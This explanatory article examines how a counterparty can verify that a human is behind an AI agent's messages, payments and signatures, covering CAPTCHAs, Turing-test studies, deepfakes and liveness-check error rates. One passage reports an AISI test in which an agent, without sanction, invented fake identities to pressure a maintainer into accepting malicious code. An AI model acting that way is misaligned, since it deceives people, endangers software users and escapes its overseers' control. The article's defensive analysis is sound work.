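# Verifying that a human is present behind an AI agent's messages, payments and signatures

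## What would a counterparty need to know to say that a human is there?

Verifying that a human is present behind an AI agent means finding out, from the outside, whether a person is behind what software writes, pays or signs. An AI agent is a program, today usually a large language model with access to tools, that takes a job in ordinary language and carries it out over many steps with some independence. Its principal is the person it works for. The counterparty is whoever deals with the agent and has to decide whether to rely on it. Many of the checks counterparties use, such as puzzles on web forms, face scans and passport checks at banks, and electronic signatures, were developed for older problems. Engineers have recently added others for agents. These checks test different things, and much of the confusion in the field comes from treating a pass on one as a pass on another.

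Maria, the hypothetical owner of a small import firm, has an agent that corresponds with a supplier, pays 18,000 euros and signs a one-year supply contract. *Why It's Time to Know Your Agent* (2026), from the trade outlet PYMNTS, describes a similar business whose agent queries suppliers, compares prices and issues purchase orders. Maria's supplier has never met her and would like to know whether she is there.

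### Six things the supplier might mean

*Presence* is the claim that a living person was in front of a sensor or device at a stated moment. The identity-proofing *Glossary* from NIST, the US standards agency, similarly describes liveness detection as a test of whether a sample comes "from a living subject that is present at the point of capture". Suppose the supplier asks for a short face scan, and Maria's warehouse manager takes it. Presence holds because a living person is in front of the phone, even though that person isn't Maria.

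*Identity* is the claim that the person is a particular one, here the Maria who owns the firm. *Uniqueness* is the claim that the person has not enrolled more than once. Maria could prove her identity truthfully and still violate uniqueness by opening one customer account with her passport and another with her driving licence to collect the supplier's introductory discount twice.

Uniqueness hardly matters for a single supply contract, but it does matter when a service allots something per person, such as votes, reviews or free samples. A service can also check uniqueness without learning identity. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a digital credential that shows its holder is a real person without revealing who, and requires an issuer to give at most one to each eligible person. An anonymous forum could then allow one verified account per credential without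 learning anyone's name.

*Authorisation* is the claim that the principal gave this agent power to act within stated limits. That claim can be false even if Maria is real, named and enrolled once. Suppose a former employee still has the password to the firm's mailbox and has connected his own agent to it. Everything the supplier has checked about Maria is true, but she has never heard of this agent. The consultant Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, advises organisations to treat a valid login session only as evidence of control over the account. It does not prove that a human performed the action. *Artificial Id* (2026) similarly argues that when an agent runs for long periods and chooses its own next steps, its possession of a user's credential is too little evidence that the user authorised a particular action.

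Authorisation covers a range of acts, most of which the principal will never look at individually. Maria may have told her agent to find a supplier, spend up to 20,000 euros and sign whatever the deal required. The agent stayed within those limits, but she has never seen the contract. *Approval* is the claim that the principal agreed to one particular act. AP2, Google's payment protocol for agents, has a separate mode for each case. In "Human Present" mode, the user sees the finished checkout and approves it. In "Human Not Present" mode, the user approves a set of constraints beforehand, and the agent later assembles a purchase and signs it with its own key. In the second mode, the merchant can verify that the purchase fits the constraints but has no evidence that anyone looked at it.

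An agent can also mistakenly report an approval that never took place. In *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 studies of assistants built around a single user and found that an assistant can treat a third party's speech as its user's own input. If a colleague says "fine, go ahead" near Maria's phone, her agent might take it as her approval.

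*Control*, finally, is the principal's continuing ability to understand, stop or change what the agent does. Say Maria read the contract on Monday and approved it. On Wednesday she loses the phone she uses to manage the agent, and the agent keeps placing orders under the contract. Her approval was genuine, but she can no longer stop the orders. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the technical work, ends with a similar standard: "a human who can still see, stop, and contest" what the system does for them.

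Lawyers put control into the idea of agency long ago. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a summary of US common law, defines an agent as someone who acts on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) words it slightly differently, as the principal's *right* of control, and the difference matters here. Maria keeps her right to call the agent off after she loses her phone. The supplier who asks whether she is in control wants to know whether she could actually do it. (Both definitions are about agents that are persons. Borrowing the vocabulary, as Loosemore points out, does not make the software one.)

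The six claims don't build on one another, so a person who has control doesn't necessarily satisfy the other five. Maria can approve the contract at her desk in the morning and be on a plane when the agent signs it, so she has approved it without being present at the signing. She can also have perfect control over an agent and ignore it for a month. The claims cover different lengths of time too. Presence applies to a single moment, authorisation lasts until it expires or she withdraws it, and control has to last as long as the agent keeps acting, which is a year for this contract.

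The supplier doesn't need all six for everything. For the emails, it probably only needs to know which firm is writing. For the 18,000 euro payment, its main worry is that Maria will later dispute it, so authorisation or approval is more useful than a face scan. The contract needs authorisation on the day of signing, and control matters for every order that follows.

### Checks that were meant to keep software out

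Most of the older checks establish hardly any of this, because their designers were solving a different problem. A CAPTCHA, the puzzle of distorted letters or pictures on a web form, is meant to let people in and keep programs out. That made sense for a site fighting spam, where software filling in the form was a bad sign. But Maria's agent is software, so a puzzle that stopped it would turn away a legitimate customer. If the agent solved the puzzle, the supplier would still know nothing more about Maria.

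Companies that filter web traffic have been moving away from asking whether a visitor is human. Automated programs now make roughly 57 percent of all web requests, according to Cloudflare figures reported in The Next Web's *The web is now mostly bots*. In *The age of agents*, written for Cloudflare, Lee observes that individual users now direct many of these programs, to plan a trip or order food, often in ways that site owners want to allow. Cloudflare writes in *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026), "There are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans." Its example is an assistant that books concert tickets, which for the site is not meaningfully different from a person booking them by hand. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) proposes a reverse CAPTCHA that admits language-model agents but keeps out simple scripts, which can repeat a request using almost no resources.

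None of this shows the supplier who is behind the agent. According to *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards, authenticating a person means verifying a lasting, embodied subject, whereas an agent is short-lived, replaceable software that somebody has to tie cryptographically to the people or organisation it acts for. Loosemore lists what the evidence with each request should establish: who runs the agent, which agent it is, who asked it to act, what they allowed, whether this request stays within that, and how to stop it and put things right. Bot defences generally don't provide this evidence. Who asked, what they allowed and how to stop it are the questions of identity, authorisation and control. The supplier may well want to know who runs the agent too, but the answer identifies a software company and is no evidence about Maria.

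The supplier may not even know that an agent is involved. Some agents identify themselves with a signed request, but others work inside the user's own browser or phone, so the supplier receives the same cookies and device signals it would get from the person.

### Two ways for a check to be wrong

A check that sorts people into accepted and rejected can accept a false claim or reject a true one. Four rates measure this.

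Two error rates apply to liveness checks, which test whether a face, voice or other biometric sample comes from a living person present now. The international standard *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (ISO/IEC, 2023) defines both. A presentation attack means showing a false sample, such as a photo or a mask, to a genuine sensor. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of these attacks that the check accepts as genuine, calculated separately for each type of attack. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine presentations that the check rejects as attacks.

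False acceptance and false rejection rates measure errors in both document checks and matching a face to a photo. *Document Authenticity Verification Requirements* (2026), from the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, defines a false acceptance as a forged or altered document that the system confirms as genuine. It defines a false rejection as a genuine document, presented with a truthful claim, that the system turns down. It leaves separate tests to cover whether the selfie matches the document and whether the selfie comes from a live person. A customer usually goes through all of these checks in one sitting, so a vendor who quotes one accuracy figure for the whole process leaves out most of what a buyer needs to know.

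Suppose a liveness check has a BPCER of 3 percent and an APCER of 20 percent against masks. In one month, 10,000 genuine customers and 10 people in masks try it.

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 genuine customers | 9,700 | 300 |
| 10 people in masks | 2 | 8 |

Of the 308 people the check turned away, 300 were genuine customers. Only two of the 9,702 people it let in were impostors, but an attacker who can retry without limit, with the same one-in-five chance each time, needs only five attempts on average to get in. The operator can make the check stricter to let fewer impostors through, but it will then usually turn away more genuine customers.

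ISO/IEC uses an example to show why each type of attack needs its own rate. Two systems face ten types of attack. The first detects 90 percent of attacks overall, catching every attack of nine types and none of the tenth. The second detects 85 percent of every type. The first has the better average, but an attacker who learns about the tenth type will beat it every time. For the same reason, a rate measured on one set of attacks can't be applied to another. The standard also covers only what happens in front of the sensor. It excludes injection attacks, which replace the sensor's data with false data, so a low APCER is no evidence that a system can resist them.

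### Keys, signatures and credentials

Evidence of authorisation or approval usually reaches a counterparty as a digital signature. A signature has no error rate of this sort, because the calculation either comes out right or it doesn't. Problems arise in the steps around the calculation.

Maria's device first generates a pair of long numbers, a private key that she keeps secret and a public key that she can give to anyone. To sign the contract, the device runs the file through a hash function, which turns it into a short string of fixed length. Changing even one comma in the contract would, for all practical purposes, produce a different string. The device then computes the signature from that string and the private key. The supplier's software uses the contract, the signature and the public key in a calculation that succeeds only if the matching private key produced the signature and the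 file hasn't changed.

NIST's *Glossary* for its general digital identity guidelines defines a signature as something that protects the authenticity and integrity of data and helps to show later who signed. It does not protect against replay. Someone who copies Maria's signed order for 18,000 euros can send it again, and the signature will still be valid. The supplier's system can reject the copy only if the order contains a serial number or an expiry time and the system checks it.

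A valid signature shows the supplier only that someone or something with the private key signed this file. The result is the same whether Maria approves the signature with her thumb on her phone or a program signs on a rented server. The usual convention, which NIST includes in its definition of a public-key certificate, is that the person named has sole control of the private key. If Maria gives her agent a copy, she no longer has sole control, and the supplier can't tell. That is a good reason to give an agent its own key.

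A credential is a statement about the holder of a key, signed by an issuer the counterparty trusts. The statement might be that the holder is Maria, or that the holder is a real person. In a delegation credential, it is that a principal has given an agent certain powers for a certain time. Maria can revoke this credential, meaning cancel it before it expires, but revocation helps only if the supplier checks for it.

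### Which checks bear on which claim

KYC in the table stands for "know your customer", the legal duty of financial firms to establish who their customers are.

| Family of checks | Claim it addresses | What Maria's supplier still would not know |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, puzzle or video call | Presence | Whether the person is Maria |
| Liveness check | Presence | Whether the person is Maria |
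| Document check and face match, as in KYC | Identity | Whether she has anything to do with this agent |
| Proof of personhood | Uniqueness | Her name, if the scheme keeps it private |
| Delegation credential | Authorisation | Whether she has seen this contract |
| Confirmation of a single act | Approval | Whether she can still stop the agent |
| Logs, stop functions, revocation | Control | Whether she is paying attention |

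Real schemes often cover more than one row. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, separates identity binding, which establishes who acts on whose behalf, from delegation, which limits each agent's authority. A supplier needs both for the authorisation row to be of much use. *Delegation Rights* (2026) argues for measures that span several rows: permission that is explicit, specific to a task and revocable, extra confirmation for risky actions, and logs that the user can read. Some schemes fit no row. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, which *Provable Authority* (2026) includes in its overview of payment systems for agents, is one of these because it authenticates the agent, which is software, to the merchant.

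Passes in several rows are stronger evidence together only if something ties them to the same person. The supplier could hold a successful face scan from the warehouse manager, a genuine image of Maria's passport, and a valid signature from a key that Maria lost in the spring, even though every check worked as designed. Comparing the scan with the passport photo should show that the face isn't Maria's. The lost key is harder to detect, because the signature is evidence of Maria only if somebody tied the key to her in the first place and she has kept it to herself ever since.

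## Can conversation, a puzzle or a video call still tell a person from a machine?

A supplier who wonders whether Maria is there will probably start by writing back to see how the answer sounds, or by suggesting a quick video call, rather than by asking for a passport or digital signature. Its website may already show visitors a puzzle. These checks cost almost nothing, and until a few years ago they were fairly good at telling people from programs. They are now much worse at it, and even a correct result supports fewer of the six claims than one might expect.

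### Conversation by text

The best evidence about text comes from versions of the Turing test, proposed by Alan Turing in 1950, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and then says which is which. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) analysed 1,023 such games, played by undergraduates and paid online participants. Each judge chatted with both for up to five minutes. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play an introverted young person who used slang, judges picked it as the human in 73 percent of games. With only a minimal instruction to seem human, it was picked in 36 percent. The judges weren't just guessing, since they picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, in only 23 percent of its games.

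Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finnish, because it was trained on less Finnish text and because everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the written language. In May 2026, 36 participants each questioned a person and ChatGPT 5.2. Games had no time limit and lasted 30 to 100 minutes. The model wrote its own role instructions, based on the description of the experiment given to the human players. Of the final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and three were too unsure to count. A study this small can't rule out that Finns can spot the model slightly better than chance, but such a slight ability would be no use to a supplier.

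Judges did worst when they relied on style. Many took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a person, and verdicts based on language were wrong more often than right. Questions aimed at the known weaknesses of language models seemed to work better, but judges tried them in only 24 of 178 rounds. Jones and Bergen had similarly found that their most accurate judges said something strange or tried to override the model's instructions, while the most common approach was small talk.

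Maria's supplier is in a harder position than any of these judges. The judges knew that exactly one of their two partners was a machine and could compare the two side by side, while the supplier has only one correspondent.

Part of the difficulty is that human readers miss traces of origin that machine text still contains. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) showed more than 3,800 people pairs of answers to questions about short stories, one written by a person and one by a model. The researchers scored the judges' sensitivity on a scale where zero means guessing. People looking for the human answer scored 1.10 when the other answer came from GPT-4, but only 0.27 when it came from GPT-5. A simple statistical model using features such as length, typos and punctuation still sorted the GPT-5 pairs correctly about 92 percent of the time. GPT-5 scored about 2 on the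 sensitivity scale when it acted as the judge.

That result came from pairs in which one answer was always a machine's, which is easier than judging a single email. But even an AI-text detector that never made a mistake could mislead the supplier, because none of the six claims is about who chose the words. If Maria's agent drafts an email and she reads it, corrects a price and sends it, the detector correctly reports AI text, although Maria was there and agreed to every word. If a fraudster who has stolen her password types an email himself, the detector correctly reports a human.

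Checking keystroke timing has the same problem. *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (2026) points out that a person who copies out AI text by hand will usually pass, because the typist really is human. The paper proposes looking for the pauses and revisions of someone composing text. This could help a teacher check whether a student wrote an essay, but a supplier has no reason to care whether Maria composed her order or copied it out.

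The supplier cares whether the person is Maria, and people are also poor at judging that. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) had ten groups of three people who knew each other well play a version of the game in which one player chatted as himself and another imitated him. The third player had ten minutes to pick the real one and succeeded in 17 of 30 rounds, which could easily be luck. Players who chose wrongly were still 72 percent confident on average.

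The researchers then built an imitator from a language model and ten years of the lead author's private messages. In 7 of 10 rounds, his friends and colleagues chose it over a human friend who was imitating him. In 13 of 20 rounds against the author himself, they chose the author. Neither result is distinguishable from chance, and the model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, was already old.

The rules of this game made the judge's job harder because players had to discuss a set topic, such as how to get a baby elephant off a skyscraper, and couldn't ask about shared memories. The supplier can ask Maria about shared memories, such as what went wrong with the first shipment of samples. A stranger would struggle with that question, but Maria's own agent could quickly find the answer in her mailbox. A good answer is therefore some evidence that the correspondent has access to Maria's records, which is a weak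 form of identity, but hardly any evidence that a human is present.

Sometimes an agent sends messages that nobody asked for. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), an agent invented several online identities and used them to press the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the agent's actions as unsanctioned, so the maintainer could not have traced the messages to a person who wanted the code accepted.

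### Puzzles, mouse movements and typing

A CAPTCHA tests whether a visitor can do a task that its designers thought was easy for people and hard for software. According to *Verification Systems Face an Identity Crisis* in Communications of the ACM, the search engine AltaVista introduced the first one on the web in 1997, which asked visitors to type out blurred, squiggly letters. Once software could read the letters, designers moved on to photographs of buses and traffic lights, and then to small logic games. Each kind of puzzle works only while software is bad at it.

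Four studies from 2026 tested AI systems on puzzles meant to tell people from machines. In February, *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used older logic puzzles and 27 new types designed for the study to defeat agents. In June, *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten types of puzzle. Some of its tests required both a correct answer and clicks and drags consistent with someone actually solving the puzzle. In September, *CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reported results on 4,000 puzzles of twenty types. In October, *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (Song, Peng and colleagues, 2026) again examined puzzles that check the interaction as well as the answer.

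| Puzzles | Month (2026) | Best AI result |
|---|---|---|
| Older logic puzzles | February | 80–100%, depending on the type |
| 27 types designed to defeat agents | February | Under 10% |
| Ten types on uncluttered pages | June | 90% |
| Harder versions of five types | June | 62% |
| Eight types, interaction also checked | June | 45% |
| Twenty types | September | 72% |
| Nine types, interaction also checked | October | 80% |

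The puzzles differ from row to row, so the rows don't form a single time series. But the two sets that check the interaction are similar enough to compare, and the best score on them rose from 45 to 80 percent in four months. Part of the gain came from better software around the models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the best score in June at 45 percent, reached 77 percent in October.

People solved 94 percent of the puzzles in Zhang and colleagues' set, and the best AI system, a small model the researchers had trained for the purpose, solved 72 percent. Suppose a visitor to the supplier's website is equally likely to be a person or that system. One solved puzzle raises the chance that the visitor is a person from 50 to 57 percent. With only one attempt allowed, the website also turns away about one person in seventeen. Allowing retries weakens the evidence further, because an earlier version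 of the same model solved 86 percent of the puzzles at least once in five attempts.

The puzzles designed to defeat agents do much better on this calculation. People solved nearly all of them and AI systems fewer than one in ten, so a pass would raise the chance that a person is present to over 90 percent. Liu and colleagues can also generate unlimited new examples, so an agent can't memorise the answers. But they chose puzzles that exploit weaknesses agents had at the beginning of 2026, such as losing track of a count or failing to drag a piece into place. AI developers are working on these weaknesses because they get in the way of ordinary office tasks, so the gap is unlikely to last for years.

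Many websites also track how a visitor moves the mouse and types. Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, trained four detectors to sort visitors into humans and bots, then tested them on recorded sessions of a real AI agent. Three of the four classified between 30 and 39 percent of the agent's sessions as human. The detectors that the researchers retrained with "agent" as a third category caught every session, even when the agent replayed mouse movements recorded from people.

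The detectors were picking up how the agent was connected to its browser. It controlled the browser through automation software, which doesn't produce the same stream of raw events as a physical mouse. Because the signal came from that connection rather than from how the agent reasons, an agent connected in another way might not produce it, and the result may be weaker support for behavioural signals than it seems. Products already vary a lot. *FP-Agent* (2026) found that some browsing agents fill in a whole text field at once, while others press keys one by one, at intervals that range from a fraction of a millisecond to tens of milliseconds.

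These systems also misjudge people with unusual habits. The computer scientist Mauro Migliardi told Communications of the ACM that someone who clears their cookies and hides their browsing data starts to look like a machine, and many of these systems make no allowance for people who respond slowly because of a disability.

Even a perfect detector would be of little use to Maria's supplier, because Maria meant an agent to fill in the order form. At best, puzzles and behavioural signals support the claim that a person is present for the few seconds they take, but not the other five claims. They still slow down crude scripts and make it harder to send a million requests, so websites have a sensible reason to keep them.

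### Voices and faces

A familiar voice on the phone used to be decent evidence of identity, but software can now convincingly clone a voice from recordings. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes an experiment in which Barrington and colleagues (2025) played people real voices and clones made with a commercial system. Listeners judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80 percent of the time. When asked whether a voice was AI-generated, they were right about 60 percent of the time.

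*The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) cites another study, in which more than 1,200 participants averaged 73 percent accuracy, although the samples came from older collections of synthetic speech. It also cites a meta-analysis by Diel and colleagues (2024) that put accuracy for audio at 62 percent, based on only eight results and with a wide margin of error. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), the least encouraging study and the closest to a real fraud, people listened to 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls and did worse than chance. They listened for hesitation and emotion, which current software imitates well, and they often mistook recordings of real people for fakes.

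An accuracy of 60 percent is worse in practice than it sounds. Suppose ten of every 1,000 callers are clones, and the supplier's staff judge both real and cloned voices correctly 60 percent of the time. They would catch six clones but wrongly suspect 396 genuine callers, and would soon stop acting on their suspicions.

Video seems to add little. In Diel and colleagues' pooled results, people detected fake video with about 57 percent accuracy, with a margin of error that included the rate expected from guessing, and the fakes in those studies are now several years old. Most such experiments use recorded clips, so they may understate what a person could notice in a live conversation. But they may also overstate it, because participants are told to expect fakes and most people on a video call are not.

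A video call can persuade even someone who is already suspicious, as the best-known case shows. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup received a message about a confidential transaction, apparently from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. The employee suspected a scam, but then joined a video call on which the chief financial officer and several other colleagues looked and sounded right. Fraudsters had fabricated all of them. The employee made 15 transfers worth about 25 million US dollars and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office.

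The employee's first instinct was correct, but the video call persuaded them to ignore it. Hong Kong police believed the fraudsters had prepared the footage in advance from existing videos of the executives. Prerecorded footage can't respond to an unexpected request, so asking the chief financial officer to turn sideways might have exposed it. Some liveness checks similarly ask for random gestures. These requests are less useful against software that changes a live person's face during the call, because that person can turn their head when asked.

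Maria's supplier has also never met her, so even on a genuine call it would have no known face or voice to compare with the woman who says she is Maria. The call would be evidence that a person is present, and also that she approves the contract if she repeated its price and length and agreed to them. It would be evidence of her identity only if the supplier could match her to something it already trusted.

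### Badges, code words and calling back

One remedy is to have software judge the call. In October 2026, Zoom added a feature that assesses the risk of deepfakes in video and audio (Sugue, 2026, *Zoom unveils AI governance tools for businesses users*). A warning from such a tool is a good reason to hang up, but the absence of one means little unless the user knows how often the tool misses fakes, and that rate will change as fakes improve.

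A different approach is to have participants prove that they are human. World, an identity project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, scans people's irises and gives each person who passes a digital credential called a World ID. Since 18 October 2026, Zoom's enterprise customers have been able to use it to show that the people on a call are humans and not deepfakes, according to *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes Before Your Next Zoom Call* (Torpey, 2026). World will put its scanners in clients' offices to sign up staff. Its first partners include several financial firms, but some of them, or their crypto arms, have also bought World's digital token, so their interest isn't independent evidence that the product works. World is also offering banks a set of tools that combines liveness checks, credentials and agent verification, according to *World brings biometric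 proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026).

The value of a "proof of human" badge depends on what the system checks during the call. If it compares the face on the screen with the person who enrolled, the badge is good evidence of presence. If it checks only that the account holder has a World ID, a fabricated face could appear under a genuine badge. In both cases the badge requires only that the account holder be human, so the fraudsters in the Arup case could have enrolled truthfully. A badge that also guaranteed the name on the screen would have stopped them from posing as the chief financial officer, but someone would have to check that name, because the credential itself supports a claim of uniqueness, not identity.

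Code words take much less effort. Maria and the supplier agree on a word in advance, ideally face to face or over a channel they already trust, and either can ask for it when something seems odd. A cloned voice doesn't help a fraudster who doesn't know the word. Knowing the word is limited evidence of identity, since it shows only that the speaker is someone Maria or the supplier told. It isn't evidence that a person is present, because software can say the word too. The check fails completely if Maria keeps the word in an email or note that her agent can read. She should also replace the word after each use, since anyone listening now knows it.

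Both people need to agree on a code word before any trouble starts. A new supplier that has only exchanged emails with Maria's agent has no trusted channel for doing this. If the supplier proposes a word by email, the agent will learn it before Maria does.

Calling back is probably the best of these remedies for a payment of 18,000 euros. The supplier ends the conversation and rings Maria on a number it got from somewhere other than the message it is checking, such as an earlier signed contract or the firm's entry in an official register. A fraudster then has to control Maria's phone line as well as imitate her, which is considerably harder. This works even if nobody at the supplier can recognise a fake voice, because the evidence is that the call went to a number known to be Maria's. The Arup employee uncovered the fraud in much the same way, and doing so before paying would have saved the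 25 million dollars.

The supplier should use the call to ask about the specific payment. Asking "Is that you, Maria?" gives it some evidence of identity. Asking her to state the amount and the destination account, without reading them out first, also gives it evidence of approval. But the call has to reach Maria herself. Fraudsters can sometimes take over a phone number or divert its calls, and Maria may let her agent answer her phone. An agent that speaks in her voice, knows the amount and account, and answers on the right number would pass the call-back without Maria knowing. The supplier could ask her beforehand whether she lets an agent take her calls, and agree with her on a number that only she answers.

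## How do liveness checks work, and how often are they fooled?

People are bad at spotting fake faces and voices, so many firms use software instead. Maria's supplier could send her a link that opens her phone's camera and asks for a selfie, and a program would then check whether the selfie shows a live person. Banks use these liveness checks to enrol customers, and some adult websites use them when checking ages. A pass is evidence only that someone is present, so Maria's warehouse manager would pass as easily as she would.

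### From camera to verdict

To start the check, an app or web page opens the camera, shows an outline to fit the face into, and takes a photo or a few seconds of video. The software then looks for a single face that is large, sharp and well lit enough to analyse, and prompts the user to move or try again if it can't find one. It also rotates and crops the picture so that the eyes and mouth are always in the same place.

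The analysis that follows can be passive or active. A passive check requires no action from the user. It looks for features of a living face, such as skin texture, blinking and tiny involuntary movements, and for traces of a fake, such as the ripple pattern that appears when a camera films a screen. An active check requires the user to do something, and some active checks flash a series of random colours on the screen and look for the reflection on the face. Lavermicocca, Carminati and Longari (2026), in *X-rated Compliance Theater*, examined ten companies that estimate the ages of visitors to adult websites from a live selfie. Six relied mainly on asking people to change their distance from the camera, three on asking for a change of expression, and one on asking for a turn of the head. A request that never varies gives much less protection than a random one, because an attacker can record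 the right response in advance.

Finally, the software usually decides by calculating a score and comparing it with a threshold. The threshold sets the balance between attacks accepted (APCER) and genuine people rejected (BPCER). In *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026) describe a stricter system in which the user has to complete every requested action in time and a single strong sign of manipulation fails the whole session.

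Face matching normally comes after the liveness check. *Virtual camera detection* (2025) explains that this order lets the system compare only genuine samples with its stored photo. A fraudster posing as Maria therefore needs a fake that looks alive and resembles her. Someone who only wants to seem like an adult needs a fake that looks like a live adult, but it doesn't have to resemble a specific person.

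### In front of the camera and behind it

A presentation attack puts something false in front of the camera, whereas an injection attack bypasses the camera by using software on the attacker's device to send false images to the app. These can be an old recording, a computer-generated face or a live face swap, in which a program replaces the attacker's face with someone else's while he moves and talks.

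Many defences against presentation attacks don't work on injected footage. Software can learn to detect a printed photo by its edges and lack of depth, a screen by its ripples, and a mask because it doesn't move like skin, but injected footage doesn't have to contain any of these traces. An old video of Maria is especially hard to detect because it shows a living face and may contain nothing synthetic. To stop it, the system has to require something the video doesn't contain or secure the route from the camera to the server, for example by checking that the camera is a physical device and that nobody has tampered with the phone. *Virtual camera detection* proposes one such method, which detects software posing as a camera.

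The standards are split in the same way. ISO/IEC 30107-3, which defines APCER and BPCER, covers only presentation attacks. CEN, the European standards committee, published a technical specification for injection attacks, CEN/TS 18099, in 2024, and ISO and IEC have since begun work on an international standard, ISO/IEC 25456. A vendor can therefore hold a certificate for presentation attacks without having been tested against injection attacks. Few vendors have been tested against both. In October 2026, Idemia Public Security, a maker of biometric systems, blocked every attack in an injection test by the laboratory BixeLab. Burt (2026), in *IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation*, described the company as joining "exclusive ranks".

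Certificates also cover less than a buyer might assume, even for presentation attacks. iBeta (2025), an accredited US laboratory, tested a face-scanning product from Identy.io over two weeks, and its letter covers version 6.3.0 of the software on one Samsung phone model and one iPhone model.

According to Paravision's *Making Sense of DHS RIVR PAD in a World of iBeta*, the ISO standard sets neither levels of difficulty nor a pass mark, so iBeta wrote its own. The easiest of its three levels has a time limit of eight hours per test subject or type of fake, according to iBeta's *ISO 30107-3 Presentation Attack Detection Confirmation Letters*. Paravision says a product must accept no attacks to pass, but is often allowed to reject up to 15 percent of genuine people, and many vendors don't publish their rejection rate. Paravision sells liveness software and did well in a rival test, so it has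 a commercial reason to stress the limits of iBeta's certificates. Even so, the certificates are limited, because a pass mark can't show which of two passing products is better.

A test with no accepted attacks also doesn't rule out a fake that sometimes works. If a fake succeeds 3 percent of the time, about one in twenty tests of 100 attempts each would still record no successes.

### The Homeland Security tests

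Tests that try the same attacks on many products are more informative. The US Department of Homeland Security runs the most detailed public ones at a facility in Maryland. Its Remote Identity Validation Rally tested liveness products in 2025, and the results came out in March 2026. According to Paravision (2026), 645 volunteers took part, using several phone models. The attacks fell into three classes: printouts and screens (A), masks and cut-out photos (B), and fakes that needed special hardware or a lot of money (C).

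The department tested six active and twelve passive systems. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports how many met each of the department's thresholds.

| | Active systems (6) | Passive systems (12) |
|---|---|---|
| Met the BPCER threshold | 2 | 8 |
| Met the APCER threshold | 3 | 1 |
| Met both | 1 | 1 |

Most of the passive systems accepted enough genuine people but also too many fakes. The comparison between the columns isn't quite fair, though, because the department ran the passive systems on pictures it had already collected, while volunteers used the active systems live, according to the vendor's press release *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026). A live test also captures errors caused by people holding the phone badly or misunderstanding an instruction. The labels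 are slightly misleading too, because Identy.io's software was tested as an active system but doesn't ask for any gestures.

The department published the results under aliases, and vendors could then choose to identify themselves. These are four of the systems whose vendors did.

| Vendor | Type of test | APCER | BPCER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identy.io | Active | 0% | 6% |
| Paravision | Passive | 1.7% | 0.5% |
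| Idemia Public Security | Active | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| Incode | Passive | about 14% | under 5% |

Identy.io's system was the only one of the eighteen to stop every attack, but Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* notes that its rate of rejecting genuine users (BPCER) exceeded the 5 percent limit. The figure for Incode is an estimate, based on Paravision's statement that the next-best passive system accepted attacks at eight times Paravision's own rate (APCER) and Incode's report that it came second. The other ten did worse still. Vendors with poor results have little reason to publish them, so vendor announcements alone give far too favorable a picture.

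Incode also explains that the department's published APCER is the rate for the worst type of fake in the worst class. That rate therefore overstates the share of all attacks that get through.

Cheaper fakes can fool a liveness check that stops more expensive ones. Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR’s biometric PAD track* reports that the passive system from the vendor Aware stopped every attack in class C, the most expensive class, but still missed the threshold for APCER, the share of fakes accepted as real. The fakes that beat it must have come from the two cheaper classes.

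The department had run a similar test in 2024, with six active and fifteen passive systems. Its limit was then 3 percent for each error rate. If a system returned no verdict, the department counted that as an error for a genuine person but not for an attack. According to Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation*, the active systems rejected between 3.5 and 58.6 percent of genuine people. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that one system missed 88 percent of screen and print attacks, although the median was 2 percent. Only four of the 21 systems met the limit for attacks, and none met both limits. According to a vendor's product page, ID R&D's *IDLive Face*, the lowest rejection rate for genuine people among those four was 8.5 percent.

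Two systems met both thresholds in the Rally, but the department had loosened those thresholds since 2024. Idemia passed with an APCER of 3.3 percent and a BPCER of 4.8 percent, and either figure would have failed in 2024. Only Paravision would have passed under the old limits. Its APCER was 3.3 percent in 2024, according to Biometric Update's *Paravision scores leading combined error rate in DHS S&T’s liveness detection demo*, and 1.7 percent in the Rally. If each test made 60 attempts, those rates would mean that two fakes succeeded in 2024 and one in the Rally, a difference of a single fake.

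The number of systems that stopped every attack fell from four to one between the two rounds. The attacks may have become harder, which could hide improvements in the products, but the rounds differ too much to tell.

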